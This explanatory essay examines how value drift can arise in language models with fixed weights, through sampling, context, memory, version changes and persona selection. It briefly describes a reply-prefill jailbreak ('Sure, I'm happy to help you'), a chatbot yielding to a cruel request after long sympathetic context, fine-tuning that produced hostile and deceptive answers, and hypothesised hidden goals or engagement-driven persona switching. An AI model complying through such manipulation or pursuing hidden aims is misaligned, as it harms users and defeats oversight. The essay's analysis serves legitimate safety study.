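# What value drift can mean for a language model whose weights stay fixed

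## What can change when the weights do not

Value drift is a change over time in what a person, a community or an AI system values. The idea is hard to apply to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. A model gets its abilities and habits from training, which usually ends before the public can use it, and its weights, the numbers that training produced, then stay fixed. Users still see these systems' behavior change, sometimes within one long conversation and sometimes from one month to the next, and there is no agreement on which of these changes count as changes in values.

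Suppose someone asks ChatGPT whether to pull the lever in the trolley problem, where a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. The answer is yes. Some weeks later, the same person asks the same question in the same words, and the answer is no. The difference may be due to chance, if the model could have given either answer on either day. The second question may also have come at the end of a long conversation about individual rights, which influenced the reply. Or ChatGPT may have saved a note about the user since the first answer and used it in the second. Finally, OpenAI may have replaced the model or changed its instructions without changing the product's name.

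A model with fixed weights can give different answers to the same question by chance. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) sent the lever question 1,000 times to one fixed version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and asked for a plain yes or no. They got yes in 41.5% of cases, no in 30.7%, an evasive answer in 26.1% and a refusal in the rest. At those rates, two consecutive requests would produce one yes and one no about a quarter of the time. Switching models can change the answers more. When the researchers put the same question to o1-mini, which OpenAI released under the ChatGPT brand in September 2024, they got yes in 99.2% of cases and no in none. They used a single wording for each dilemma, so the figures describe answers to that wording, not either model's ethics in general.

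ChatGPT was already giving inconsistent moral advice two weeks after its release. On December 14, 2022, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, asked it in several wordings whether to sacrifice one person to save five, starting a new conversation each time. Some replies argued for the sacrifice and others against. The researchers then showed these replies to people in an online experiment. The advice shifted their moral judgments, but 80% of them believed they would have judged the same way without it.

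### How a model produces a reply

A language model is a network of simple connected units, and each connection has a weight, a number that controls how strongly one unit affects another. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains learning as the updating of these weights. Telling a deployed model that it did a good job does not change them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) says that developers usually train a model, then freeze, evaluate and deploy it. They may later use feedback from users to train a successor, but that training happens apart from the conversations and produces a new set of weights.

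Text goes in and comes out as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, the weights fix a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the reply is complete. If c stands for the text at the start and y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on for the tokens of the reply, then

P(y | c) = P(y₁ | c) × P(y₂ | c, y₁) × P(y₃ | c, y₁, y₂) × …

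Chance enters when each token is drawn. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draws favour the most likely tokens, and a low temperature makes replies more repeatable. An early token also affects everything after it, so if a reply starts with "Yes", it will probably go on to give reasons for pulling the lever.

The starting text c is the context. It normally opens with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the provider or an app developer places before anything the user types, and it ends with the user's latest message. The conversation so far comes in between, because the model keeps no record of it. OpenAI's developer guide *Conversation state* describes each request as "independent and stateless", and a conversation continues only because the software sends the earlier turns again. OpenAI can resend them for the developer, but it still bills every earlier token in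 the chain as input. In an example from Anthropic's guide, a two-word greeting to Claude takes up 12 input tokens, and the next request, which contains the greeting, the reply and a new question, takes up 30.

A thread is one continuing conversation, or one continuing run of a model working through a task by itself. The context window limits how much text the model can process at once. For the GPT-4o version in the trolley experiment, the limit is 128,000 tokens, and a thread that exceeds it must be cut or condensed. A thread also need not be an accurate record of what the model wrote. Anthropic tells developers that earlier turns attributed to Claude don't have to come from Claude, so a developer can write a line, attribute it to the model and have the model continue from there.

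Two other kinds of text can enter the context. In retrieval, software searches a collection of documents, or the web, and pastes what it finds in front of the model. A memory store is a database where an application keeps notes from earlier sessions to add to later ones. Neither changes the weights. The Oxford initiative points out that someone can delete a harmful document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* reports that stored memories and revised instructions are already arriving in products. It expects routine updates to a deployed model's weights to come later, because companies would first need good answers on privacy, poisoned data and how to undo a bad update. Some research designs do learn in use, such as Google's Titans, which pairs a frozen core with a small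 module that rewrites its own weights whenever it encounters surprising input. The puzzle of drift under fixed weights doesn't apply to such a system, because some of its weights change.

A model's name can stay the same while the model behind it changes. A snapshot is an identifier for one fixed version of a model, while an alias is a name that the provider can point at newer versions. The two can look alike. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that version, but claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself a snapshot. OpenAI's *chat-latest* is an alias for whichever "Instant" model ChatGPT is using at the time. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* for July 2026, requests to gpt-5.6 go to gpt-5.6-sol. Product names can also stay the same after an update, as with the update to GPT-5.5 Instant that OpenAI announced on May 28, 2026.

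Anthropic promises that the weights behind a snapshot's identifier will not change, but warns that the software around them can, including the safety classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and replies) and the code that samples tokens. It expects the resulting differences in behaviour to be minor, and says such an update is the most likely cause when a stable model starts to behave oddly.

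### What counts as a value

The trolley answers are behavior, and inferring values from behavior requires a definition of a value. The most workable definition for a language model is a disposition, meaning a stable tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances. By this definition, a model values honesty if it advises honesty across a wide range of situations in which a lie would be convenient. The model need not have feelings or understanding. The definition also leaves out the model's statements about itself, and there is good evidence for doing so.

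*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) turned statements from psychological questionnaires on traits such as empathy and impulsiveness into 2,262 realistic requests for advice. Each request left open two courses of action, one that fitted the statement and one that went against it. The paper then compared the advice of 25 models with the same models' ratings of the questionnaire statements. The ratings predicted the advice poorly. For example, models often endorsed thinking before acting but recommended the impulsive option.

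Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices show, and *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compares answers to a standard values questionnaire with choices in concrete scenarios, and reports a weak match for both people and models. So if a model describes its values differently in June than it did in May, one narrow kind of behavior has changed, and we can infer little from that about the advice it will give.

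Erratic conduct is a reason to doubt that a model's behaviour reveals any values, but not a conclusive one. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) asked GPT, Mistral and Llama models to reason within one school of ethics at a time, translated the replies into logical statements and looked for contradictions. The rate of contradiction reached 78%. This makes it hard to credit these models with a coherent moral theory. It is a smaller problem for crediting them with dispositions, which can be narrow and can conflict, as they do in people. Some dispositions are also very steady. When Taubenfeld and colleagues sampled 20 replies to each request and told the models to commit to one course of action, on average more than 91% of a model's replies agreed with one another, even on questions that split human raters evenly. A model's consistency seems to depend a good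 deal on the question and on whether the prompt lets it hedge.

A disposition is also tied to circumstances, so a changed reply does not by itself show a changed disposition. Someone who is blunt with close friends and tactful with strangers has the same manners in both settings. A model's reply may change because it was sampled again from the same probabilities, or because the same disposition produces a different reply in a different situation. The change is evidence of a new disposition only once both explanations have been ruled out.

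van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, measured how large the innocent variation can be. They collected 2,939 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and had four models assign the blame. First they repeated identical requests. GPT-4.1 failed to give the same verdict three times running for 3.9% of the dilemmas, and DeepSeek V3 for 13.4%. Then they made trivial edits, such as a change in the weather, and 7.5% of verdicts flipped, which is no more than repetition could produce. Retelling the story from another point of view, with the same conflict and the same facts, flipped 24.3%.

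Moving the instructions within a prompt can change a model's verdicts, which makes it harder to track a model over time. On a sample of 100 unedited dilemmas, van Nuenen and Sachdeva moved the same instructions from the user's message into the system prompt, and 22.5% of verdicts changed. For GPT-4.1 the figure was 39%, although it was the most consistent of the four models when the prompt stayed the same. A model that gives consistent verdicts on repeated runs may therefore still change them when a developer rearranges the prompt. When the researchers dropped the instructions and submitted only the dilemma, the share of replies that blamed the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. Another model had to sort those free-form replies into categories, and human checkers agreed only moderately on the finer ones, but sorting errors are unlikely to explain so large a fall. Two observers who tested the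 same weights through different interfaces could easily reach different conclusions about the model's moral views.

### Four kinds of drift

A little notation keeps these possibilities apart. The chance of a reply y is

P(y | w, s, m, h, x)

where w is the weights, s the provider's settings and system prompt, m any memory and retrieved text, h the thread so far and x the latest message. The context c of the earlier formula consists of the system prompt together with m, h and x. The rest of s is machinery that the model never receives as text, such as the temperature and the safety classifiers.

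For questions about values, what a reply does matters more than its exact words. Let A be the set of replies that count as a certain act, such as every reply that recommends pulling the lever in a trolley problem. The probabilities of those replies add up to P(A | w, s, m, h, x), the chance of the act in one situation. A disposition is the pattern in that chance across a range of situations, and a single reply is one sample from one of those situations.

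A provider or a regulator usually wants to know about the whole record of a model's conduct. That depends on what people bring to it. Let D be the mix of users' requests, meaning the share of traffic made up of each combination of message, thread and memory. Overall conduct is then the average

C(A) = Σ D(m, h, x) × P(A | w, s, m, h, x)

with the sum running over all those combinations. Four kinds of drift follow, according to which term moves.

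| Kind of drift | What changes | Who sees it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation drift | h, the thread so far | the user of that thread | until the thread ends or its text drops out of the context |
| Memory drift | m, stored or retrieved text | anyone whose sessions draw on that store | until someone deletes or replaces the text, or the software stops retrieving it |
| Version drift | w, s or both | everyone who uses that name | until the provider's next change |
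| Population drift | D, the mix of requests | whoever looks at the overall record | as long as the new mix lasts |

In a conversation of several turns, h includes the model's own earlier replies, so drift can build on itself. If the model happens to sample an unusual reply in the third turn, that reply becomes part of the input to the fourth, and a chance variation can become a pattern. If the application then saves a summary of the thread to m, the conversation drift can carry over into later conversations as memory drift.

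Version drift differs from the other items on the list because it may involve new weights. If OpenAI points an alias at a newer model, the same name now refers to different weights. The service has changed, but no frozen model has changed its behavior. Users may reasonably care about this more than about anything else on the list. Pfeffer and colleagues observe that people build trust in ChatGPT as a brand rather than in a particular version. But a study that finds a named model answering differently in spring and autumn cannot, on that evidence alone, show what fixed weights can do. A change of system prompt leaves the weights fixed, although from outside it can look identical to a change of model.

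Population drift can appear when the mix of questions changes, even if the model and its settings stay the same. In the trolley experiment by Pfeffer and colleagues, GPT-4o answered yes to the lever question 41.5% of the time. It never answered yes to the footbridge version, in which the only way to save the five is to push a man to his death. If users send the two questions equally often, the overall rate of yes is about 21%. If the lever question grows to nine in ten of the requests, the rate rises to about 37%. A dashboard tracking the overall rate would make the model look increasingly willing to sacrifice one person for five, even though its odds of answering yes to each question had not changed.

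The notation does not determine which of these changes are changes of values. Someone who identifies the model with w will say that its values cannot change when only h or m does, though they would have to account for research on whether text in the context works like a temporary update to the weights. Someone who thinks of the model as a character or a service may count some changes in h or m as changes of values.

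### Older senses of the term

People used the term "value drift" before anyone applied it to chatbots. On the EA Forum, where effective altruists discuss how to do the most good with their money and careers, it means a change in the values of an individual or a community. The Alignment Forum's *Value Drift* entry extends the term to AI systems whose goals shift as they learn and interact with the world. Marisa, who interviewed eighteen effective altruists for an undergraduate thesis, believes that rationalist writers on AI safety used the term first, and that people worried about their own commitment fading then adopted it.

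Marisa credits Darius Meissner, another writer on the forum, with separating value drift from lifestyle drift, in which people's behaviour changes because their circumstances do. A donor who stops giving after losing a job may care as much as ever. One can ask the donor, and see whether they give again when they have the money. The corresponding test for a language model is to restore the old circumstances exactly, with the same weights and settings and an empty thread, and see whether the model behaves as it did before.

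Machine learning researchers also use the term "value drift" for shifts during training, when the weights do change. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. They put 550 questions on eleven contested topics to successive saved copies of each model and had GPT-4o judge whether each reply supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. They defined a model's value on a topic as the average probability of each stance over all the questions and sampled replies, and drift as the difference in that average between two copies. This measure is similar in form to the average C(A) above, but it uses a fixed set of test questions in place of real users.

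Most of the movement came early, during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies, and its direction depended on the examples. When a small Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, its share of neutral replies about immigration rose by 38 percentage points within the first tenth of the training steps. When the same model was trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks, that share rose by one point and the replies moved towards support instead. Preference optimization, the later stage in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies, usually changed much less. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the pairs, whose two replies tended to express nearly the same values. However, one preference optimization method raised support for climate action by 27 points.

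## The view that nothing drifts because only the input changes

The models that Bhatia and colleagues followed drifted because training was changing their weights. There is a simple argument that the values of a model whose training is over cannot drift at all. The weights determine how the model would respond to every possible context, including those nobody has sent yet. A long conversation changes the context and therefore the reply, but not the rule that connects contexts to replies.

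*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) states this rule formally. The next step depends only on the text currently in the context window, so generation is a Markov chain that starts from the prompt. The randomness in sampling can also count as part of the input. *Heads or Tails* (2025) describes sampling as a function that takes the model's probabilities and a random number and returns a token. Once the random numbers are given, the whole process is deterministic.

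Suppose a chatbot declines to help a user write a cruel message to a former partner. After sixty turns of sympathetic talk about the breakup, the user asks again and the chatbot agrees. A defender of the fixed-function view would deny that the model became crueler. On this view, the model already had a disposition to agree after those sixty turns when it was released, and the late reply only revealed it. A tester could have found the disposition on release day by pasting in the same turns. The defender would also object to the term "belief drift" in AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), which reports such drift from accumulated context without any update to the weights, and to "persona drift" in *The Assistant Axis* (2026).

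The defender can also point out that the change is easy to undo. A new thread with the same settings and no stored memories gives the model exactly the same probabilities as before the sixty turns, provided that the serving software is the same as well as the weights. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) explains that two programs running the same weights generally compute different scores for the next token, because computers round their sums and the order of addition affects the rounding.

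Engineers have practical reasons to hold this view. *Grounded Inference* (2026) treats it as a design error to use the context window as a running record of facts and settings, as if the model itself kept state.

### When a model ought to vary

A good policy depends on context. A model should probably tell a nurse who asks the maximum safe dose of a painkiller, but it should respond differently if the person asking has spent the past ten turns describing a wish to die. Giving both people the same reply would be more consistent but much worse. We should therefore expect a well-behaved model to act differently in its sixtieth turn than in its first.

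An account of drift therefore has to distinguish it from proper sensitivity to context. A reasonable test is whether the added text gives a good reason for the new conduct. The wish to die, for example, is a good reason to withhold the dose. *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* (2023) found that unrelated paragraphs, conversation topics and text formats all significantly changed the values that models expressed on psychological questionnaires, even though a change of format is no reason to hold different values.

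The most detailed evidence comes from Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*. They had five models make more than 1.2 million choices between pairs of options. The models chose either with no task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, including "vibes" and life expectancy. The task affected the models' choices far more than rewording the prompt or changing the temperature did.

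Some of this variation is easy to defend, because a video script speaks in the user's voice and the user may want a livelier opinion than a school essay would contain. But life expectancy is the same in both, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's choices about it differed significantly in six of the ten pairings of tasks. In another experiment, Trhlik and colleagues estimated how models trade off 50 outcomes, for example how many lives in one region equal one life in another. The broad ordering held up, but the exchange rates shifted by a median factor of 2.47, and it is hard to see why writing a Reddit post should change the relative worth of a life.

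Trhlik and colleagues conclude that a model has a "context-indexed family of stances" rather than a single system of preferences. Someone who holds that only the input changes can accept this, because such a family is a fixed function from contexts to stances. But "the model's values" then refers to the whole function, which nobody can write down or test in full.

In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models across 625 scenarios and treated each model's answers as a distribution. In their framework, the values a model expresses depend jointly on its weights, its context and the reasoning it writes before answering. They report that answers vary around a stable center. For 11 of 21 representative models, the spread was smaller than in any national group in the World Values Survey, a large international poll. They also argue that this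 center resists correction, but part of their evidence is a test of predicting the emoji in tweets, which has little to do with values.

*EigenBench* (2025) suggests that context can matter much more than the weights. It scored five models on their values under each of five persona prompts, including a utilitarian and a Taoist one. The prompt explained 79% of the variation in scores and the model 21%. Milder prompts would presumably explain less of the variation.

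None of this shows whether the chatbot in the breakup conversation went wrong. To judge that, we need to compare its sixtieth reply with what a decent adviser would say after the same sixty turns. The standard has to come from outside the model, because a model can be a fixed function whether its replies stay kind throughout or turn cruel after sixty turns.

### Masked, triggered or changed

For decades, philosophers have studied when an object's dispositions change, mostly using glasses and electrical wires as examples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) starts from the analysis that an object is disposed to do something in certain conditions if it would do it in those conditions. A fragile glass is one that would break if struck. Several counterexamples show that this analysis is too simple.

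In 1994, C. B. Martin described a device attached to a live wire that makes the wire go dead whenever a conductor touches it. The wire is live, but it would not conduct if touched, because the touch would remove its disposition to conduct. Mark Johnston and Alexander Bird discussed a fragile glass in protective packing. The glass would not break if struck, but it would still be disposed to break, because the packing blocks the effect of that disposition without removing it. Philosophers say that the packing masks the fragility.

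These cases suggest three readings of the breakup conversation. The sixty turns may have masked the model's disposition to refuse cruel requests, as packing masks fragility. They may have triggered another disposition it already had, to go along with people who have confided in it. Or they may have removed the disposition to refuse, as the device removes the wire's disposition. The fixed-function view allows only the first two readings, and its main evidence is that the model refuses again once the context is gone.

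The model's recovery in a new thread is weaker evidence against drift than it looks, because a real change can also be reversible. David Lewis wrote in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997) that "dispositions come and go". Annoyances can make a man irascible, and peace and quiet can soothe him again. His calm on Sunday does not show that he only seemed irascible on Friday. In the same way, the model's recovery shows that the change was easy to undo, not that there was no change.

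Another of Lewis's examples gives the defender better support. A sorcerer resolves to cast a protective spell on a glass the moment anything strikes it, so the glass would not break if struck. But it is an exact duplicate of other glasses from the same production line, and they are fragile, so Lewis concludes that it is fragile too. His principle is that exact duplicates under the same laws of nature have the same dispositions. A copy of the weights in the middle of the breakup conversation is an exact duplicate of a copy in a new thread, so by Lewis's principle the two have the same dispositions.

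This argument works only if the dispositions belong to the weights. A running thread includes its text, so two threads with different text aren't duplicates. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to a virtual entity bound to a thread of conversation, and *The persona selection model* considers the idea that the Assistant is a person inside a simulation. If the values belong to that entity or that person, Lewis's principle allows them to change.

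Other philosophers deny that duplicates must have the same dispositions. Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen hold that a glass in packing is no longer disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without the packing. A defender of the fixed function could likewise say that the model is disposed to refuse cruel requests except after sixty turns of a certain kind. No later reply could refute such a description, because the defender can add any reply that doesn't fit to the list of exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar worry that analyses relying on "standard conditions" may amount to the claim that the glass would break if struck, unless it didn't.

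David Manley and Ryan Wasserman's proposal is more useful for testing a model. They hold that an object has a disposition if it would show it in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases. In the notation from the previous section, we can keep the thread h fixed, try many different next messages x, and average the results:

V(A | h) = Σ q(x) × P(A | w, s, m, h, x)

Here A could be the set of replies that help someone be cruel, and q(x) is the share of the test made up of message x. Suppose that, with everything else held constant, V is 2% for an empty thread and 40% after the sixty turns, even though most of the test messages have nothing to do with the breakup. Whatever the user is now talking to has a different disposition, in the ordinary sense of the word. If the increase appears only when the user mentions the former partner, it is better described as a narrow trigger.

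The result depends on q, so someone has to decide which messages to include in the test and how much to weight each one. The encyclopedia raises the same difficulty for Manley and Wasserman, who must weigh infinitely many cases.

### Whether the argument also applies to people

A woman might give a tenth of her income to charity at twenty and think charity is a waste of money at forty. Some function maps a person's complete history to her conduct, and it returns generosity for this woman's history up to twenty and indifference for her history up to forty. Because the function is the same at both ages, the fixed-function argument implies that her values never changed.

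This redescription is standard in the theory of reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn from rewards. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) defines an agent as a function from histories to probabilities of actions. A history is the full sequence of what the agent has done and observed. The definition covers agents that never stop learning, including those that adjust their own network weights. It also fits the design in *Recursive State-Augmented Language Models* (2026), which adds a persistent state to a language model. The state changes after each exchange, but in the deterministic version it is still a function of the history.

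Abel and colleagues also prove that the opposite description is always available. Any agent in any environment behaves exactly as if it were switching between members of a set of other agents as its history grows, and there are infinitely many such sets. The woman could be one unchanging policy, or a generous agent that gave way to an indifferent one. Her conduct is the same under both descriptions, so we can't use it to determine which is correct.

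The fixed-function argument is trivial as a proof that values never change, because it would also rule out value drift in people. It would even rule out drift in the models that Bhatia and colleagues trained, since the models' weights at each step were a function of the starting weights, the training examples and some random numbers.

The view is useful for understanding where a change is stored. A model's history is text, separate from the weights, so someone can delete it, replay it or give it to another copy of the model. A person's history has changed her brain, so nobody can return a woman of forty to who she was at twenty by taking away the two decades since.

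Evidence could refute one version of the view, which counts something as drift only if the same complete context produces different probabilities at different times. A frozen model on unchanged software shows no drift by this test. *Delta N-gram* (2026) uses a similar measure on a language model that does change. It writes new material into the model's internal memory tables and checks how far the model's representation of one fixed context moves.

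The test requires the complete context, including any notes from earlier sessions. Those notes may become quite important. *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* predicts that models with lasting memories will accumulate new beliefs and behaviors.

### A context that acts like new weights

The argument so far relies on a clear distinction between the weights and the input. Dherin, Munn and colleagues proved a theorem in *Learning without training* (2025) that makes this distinction seem less important.

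Most large language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of similar blocks. Each block has two main parts. An attention layer combines information from the other tokens into a list of numbers, called a vector, for the token the block is working on. A small network called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms that vector without using the other tokens. The theorem concerns the MLP's first matrix of weights. It states that the block gives the same output with the context as it would without the context but with that matrix altered:

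T(c, x; W) = T(x; W + ΔW)

ΔW = W(a₁ − a₀)a₀ᵀ / ‖a₀‖²

The symbols have these meanings:

- T is the output of the block.
- x is the query token, the one whose output we want, and c is the rest of the context.
- W is the MLP's first weight matrix, and ΔW is the change to it.
- a₀ is the attention layer's output for x alone, and a₁ is its output for x with the context present.
- a₀ᵀ is a₀ written as a row instead of a column, and ‖a₀‖² is the sum of the squares of its entries, which must not be zero.

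Since a₀ᵀa₀ equals ‖a₀‖², multiplying the altered matrix by a₀ gives Wa₀ + W(a₁ − a₀), which is Wa₁. The rest of the MLP therefore receives exactly what it would have received with the context in place. The change ΔW is a column multiplied by a row, so all its rows are multiples of one row, which makes it a rank-1 matrix.

To illustrate the two routes, let W be [[2,0],[0,3]], which doubles the first number in a vector and triples the second. Suppose the attention output is (1,0) without the context and (1,1) with it.

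With the context, the MLP computes W(1,1) = (2,3). To get the same output without the context, we take the difference a₁ − a₀ = (0,1), which W maps to (0,3). Multiplying that column by the row (1,0) and dividing by 1 gives ΔW = [[0,0],[3,0]]. The altered matrix is [[2,0],[3,3]], and applying it to (1,0) gives (2,3).

This is a serious objection to the argument from frozen weights. If an engineer had changed W to [[2,0],[3,3]], everyone would agree that the model was different. The context has the same effect on this output. Rank-1 edits can also matter a good deal in practice. Dherin and colleagues note that other researchers have used them to change the facts a language model gives.

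The engineer's edit would stay in place, but the theorem's edit is never stored as a matrix. Dherin and colleagues call it "implicit" because the hardware never carries it out. The computer holds W = [[2,0],[0,3]] throughout the example. If we delete the context, a₁ equals a₀ and ΔW is zero.

The update also depends on the query token. Suppose another token has an attention output of (0,1) without the context and (1,1) with it. The correct result is again (2,3), but the altered matrix from the first example gives (0,3), as if there were no context. This token needs a different update, [[0,2],[0,0]]. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the theorem to every token position and every block, and each position has its own update. The result covers one step of generation, so a 300-token reply needs a new calculation at each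 step.

Even for a single token, more than one update works. In the first example, [[0,0],[3,3]] would also give (2,3). The theorem gives the smallest change, measured by the sum of the squares of the matrix entries. In realistic transformers, part of the attention output also bypasses the MLP, so the equality requires changing a bias, a constant that the block adds at the end.

The theorem holds for any prompt and any weights, including the random weights of an untrained network, so it can't show on its own that a model has learned anything from its context. Dherin and colleagues offer experimental evidence of such learning. They prompted a small transformer with example pairs from a linear regression problem, where the task is to infer a simple numerical rule, and separately trained its MLP weights on the same pairs. Errors fell in similar ways, and the implicit updates pointed in much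 the same direction as the real ones. Neither study tested a model trained on language.

Another experiment tested whether one fixed weight update could replace a context for all queries. In a one-block transformer, an update fitted to as many as 100 sample queries came close to reproducing the context's effect on queries outside the sample. If this method worked for large language models, a developer could save the influence of a long conversation in the weights and delete the text, and the model would then have changed even for someone who counts only changes to the weights.

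Without that step, "fixed weights" describes only what the computer keeps from one request to the next. It puts no useful limit on how differently a model can behave within a thread because, by the theorem, context can have the same effect on any single output as an edit to the weights. The equivalent edit differs from token to token, however, so no single edited model corresponds to the chatbot after sixty turns. The theorem also applies to every harmless addition to a prompt, such as the word "please". If each implicit update were a change of values, a model's values would change with almost every word it read.

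## The views that a character, an agent or a service drifts

When people call a chatbot honest or cruel, they usually mean the character that seems to be speaking, the agent that has worked on their files for a month, or the service they pay for. Each of these can change while the weights stay fixed, and some may survive a change of weights. Theories that place values in the model's calculation instead can imply that its values change whenever someone adds "please" to a prompt, or that they never change, and these two conclusions are about equally unhelpful.

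### The character

A language model first learns to continue text such as novels, news reports and forum arguments. Most of that text is by people or about them, so predicting it well requires some grasp of what they want and know. *The persona selection model* (Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah, Anthropic, February 2026) gives an example. A version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had not yet been trained as an assistant was given a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job he secretly wants too. In the model's continuation, David gives her a lukewarm reference.

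We can say what David values without supposing that the network values it too. The pseudonymous writer janus built a general account on this idea in the 2022 essay *Simulators*, which treats the trained model as a simulation engine and the characters as what it simulates. The same engine might produce a knowledgeable physician on one prompt and a Shakespearean villain on another (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026, *Where is the Mind?*). *Role play with large language models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) instead uses the idea of role play to describe a chatbot's apparent deception in everyday psychological terms without ascribing to the model human characteristics it lacks.

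On either account, the late reply in the breakup conversation doesn't require a change in anyone's values. The model was playing a principled adviser, and sixty turns later it was playing a loyal friend with fewer scruples. But if a model can easily take up and drop any number of characters, it is hard to see how any character's values could last long enough to drift.

Post-training consists almost entirely of dialogues between a user and an "Assistant". In *The persona selection model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah argue that this training refines the model's picture of who the Assistant is. They consider it risky to attribute goals or values to the network but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, as one would to Linda or David. If they are right, the Assistant's traits are the best guide to what a chatbot will do, and drift is a change in those traits or a switch to another character.

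Context alone can produce a rudimentary Assistant. In 2021, researchers took a model that had only learned to continue text and, without changing its weights, began its context with fourteen conversations in which an assistant behaved helpfully. When a user's request followed, the most likely continuation was another helpful reply.

Other evidence comes from training that does change the weights. Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 pieces of insecure code. The model then gave hostile, violent or deceptive answers to half of the test questions, while models trained on secure code gave none. *The persona selection model* explains this by what the code suggests about the person who wrote it. Someone who slips security holes into a stranger's program is probably malicious, so the training made the Assistant more like a malicious person. When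 researchers changed the prompts so that the user asked for insecure code, the broad misbehavior did not appear.

Chen and colleagues (2025), whom both papers cite, found directions inside the network that correspond to traits such as malice and sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. Training data can push a model along these directions, but so can a system prompt or a few examples in the context, which don't change the weights.

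### How text selects a character

If a model treats the text so far as evidence about who is speaking, Bayes' rule gives the size of each update. For two candidate personas,

posterior odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ

The prior odds compare how probable the two personas are before any evidence. Each likelihood ratio (LR) is the probability that the first persona would give a particular reply, given the text before it, divided by the probability that the second would.

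Suppose a medical chatbot has two possible personas, one careful and one careless. At the start of a thread, the careless one has a probability of 1 in 1,000, so its odds are 1 to 999. The developer has pasted in ten sample replies that state figures without checking them, and each is twice as likely to come from the careless persona as from the careful one. Each reply therefore doubles the odds. Ten doublings multiply them by 1,024, giving odds of 1,024 to 999, or a probability of just over 50%.

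Most of the change happens between the fifth and fifteenth such replies, when the probability of the careless persona rises from 3% to 97%. A tester who stopped at the fifth reply would see almost nothing wrong. Better training that lowered the persona's starting probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million would only delay even odds from the tenth reply to the twentieth.

Suppose the careless persona fails to check a drug's dose 60% of the time, and the careful one 1% of the time. The chatbot would skip the check in about 1% of cases at the start of the thread and about 31% after the ten replies, even if none of the replies had mentioned drugs. The rate rises because the odds have shifted toward the careless persona, although neither persona has become more careless. The trolley dashboard's overall rate moved in much the same way when users asked a different mix of questions.

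It matters who wrote the ten replies. Had the chatbot produced them itself, by sampling from its own probabilities, they could not have shifted the odds on average:

Σ P(y) × P(careless | y) = P(careless)

Here y stands for each reply the chatbot might write next, and P(y) is the probability that it writes that reply. In a few threads the chatbot happens to write something careless, which raises the probability of the careless persona, but in most it writes something careful, which lowers that probability slightly. Over many threads the two effects cancel out. So if a large share of threads drift in the same direction, either text that the model did not write, such as the users' messages, caused the drift, or the model is not updating as Bayes' rule requires.

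Real models may well depart from the rule. For example, ten near-copies of one reply should count as little more evidence than a single copy, because each is easy to predict from the last, but a model could easily give them too much weight. A model also doesn't necessarily contain anything like a list of personas with probabilities attached. Marks, Lindsey and Olah discuss the related idea that fine-tuning works like Bayesian updating, and find it somewhat stronger than the evidence supports.

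A single piece of text can also have as much effect as ten. People who want a harmful answer from a model often write the opening of its reply for it, such as "Sure, I'm happy to help you". The model then tends to comply, because refusing would be an odd way to continue.

### What the character may leave out

Marks, Lindsey and Olah are unsure how complete their account is, and they describe a range of views with two extremes. One extreme is the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, that the network has alien goals of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask. The other is the "operating system" view that the network only runs the simulation and all the goals belong to the characters in it.

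An intermediate possibility is that post-training might create a simple mechanism that chooses which persona to use. A system trained to keep users engaged could learn to change persona whenever a user seemed bored. Its conversations would then drift towards whatever held people's attention. No persona would have that aim, so a tester who questioned each one about its values would miss this tendency.

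Stories can also have a direction that no character intends. In the television series *Breaking Bad*, a chemistry teacher gradually turns into a drug lord. *The persona selection model* raises the possibility of a network predicting a similar plot for the Assistant, who would be sincerely helpful at first and corrupt later. The early replies would give no sign of the later corruption, because the Assistant would not yet be planning it.

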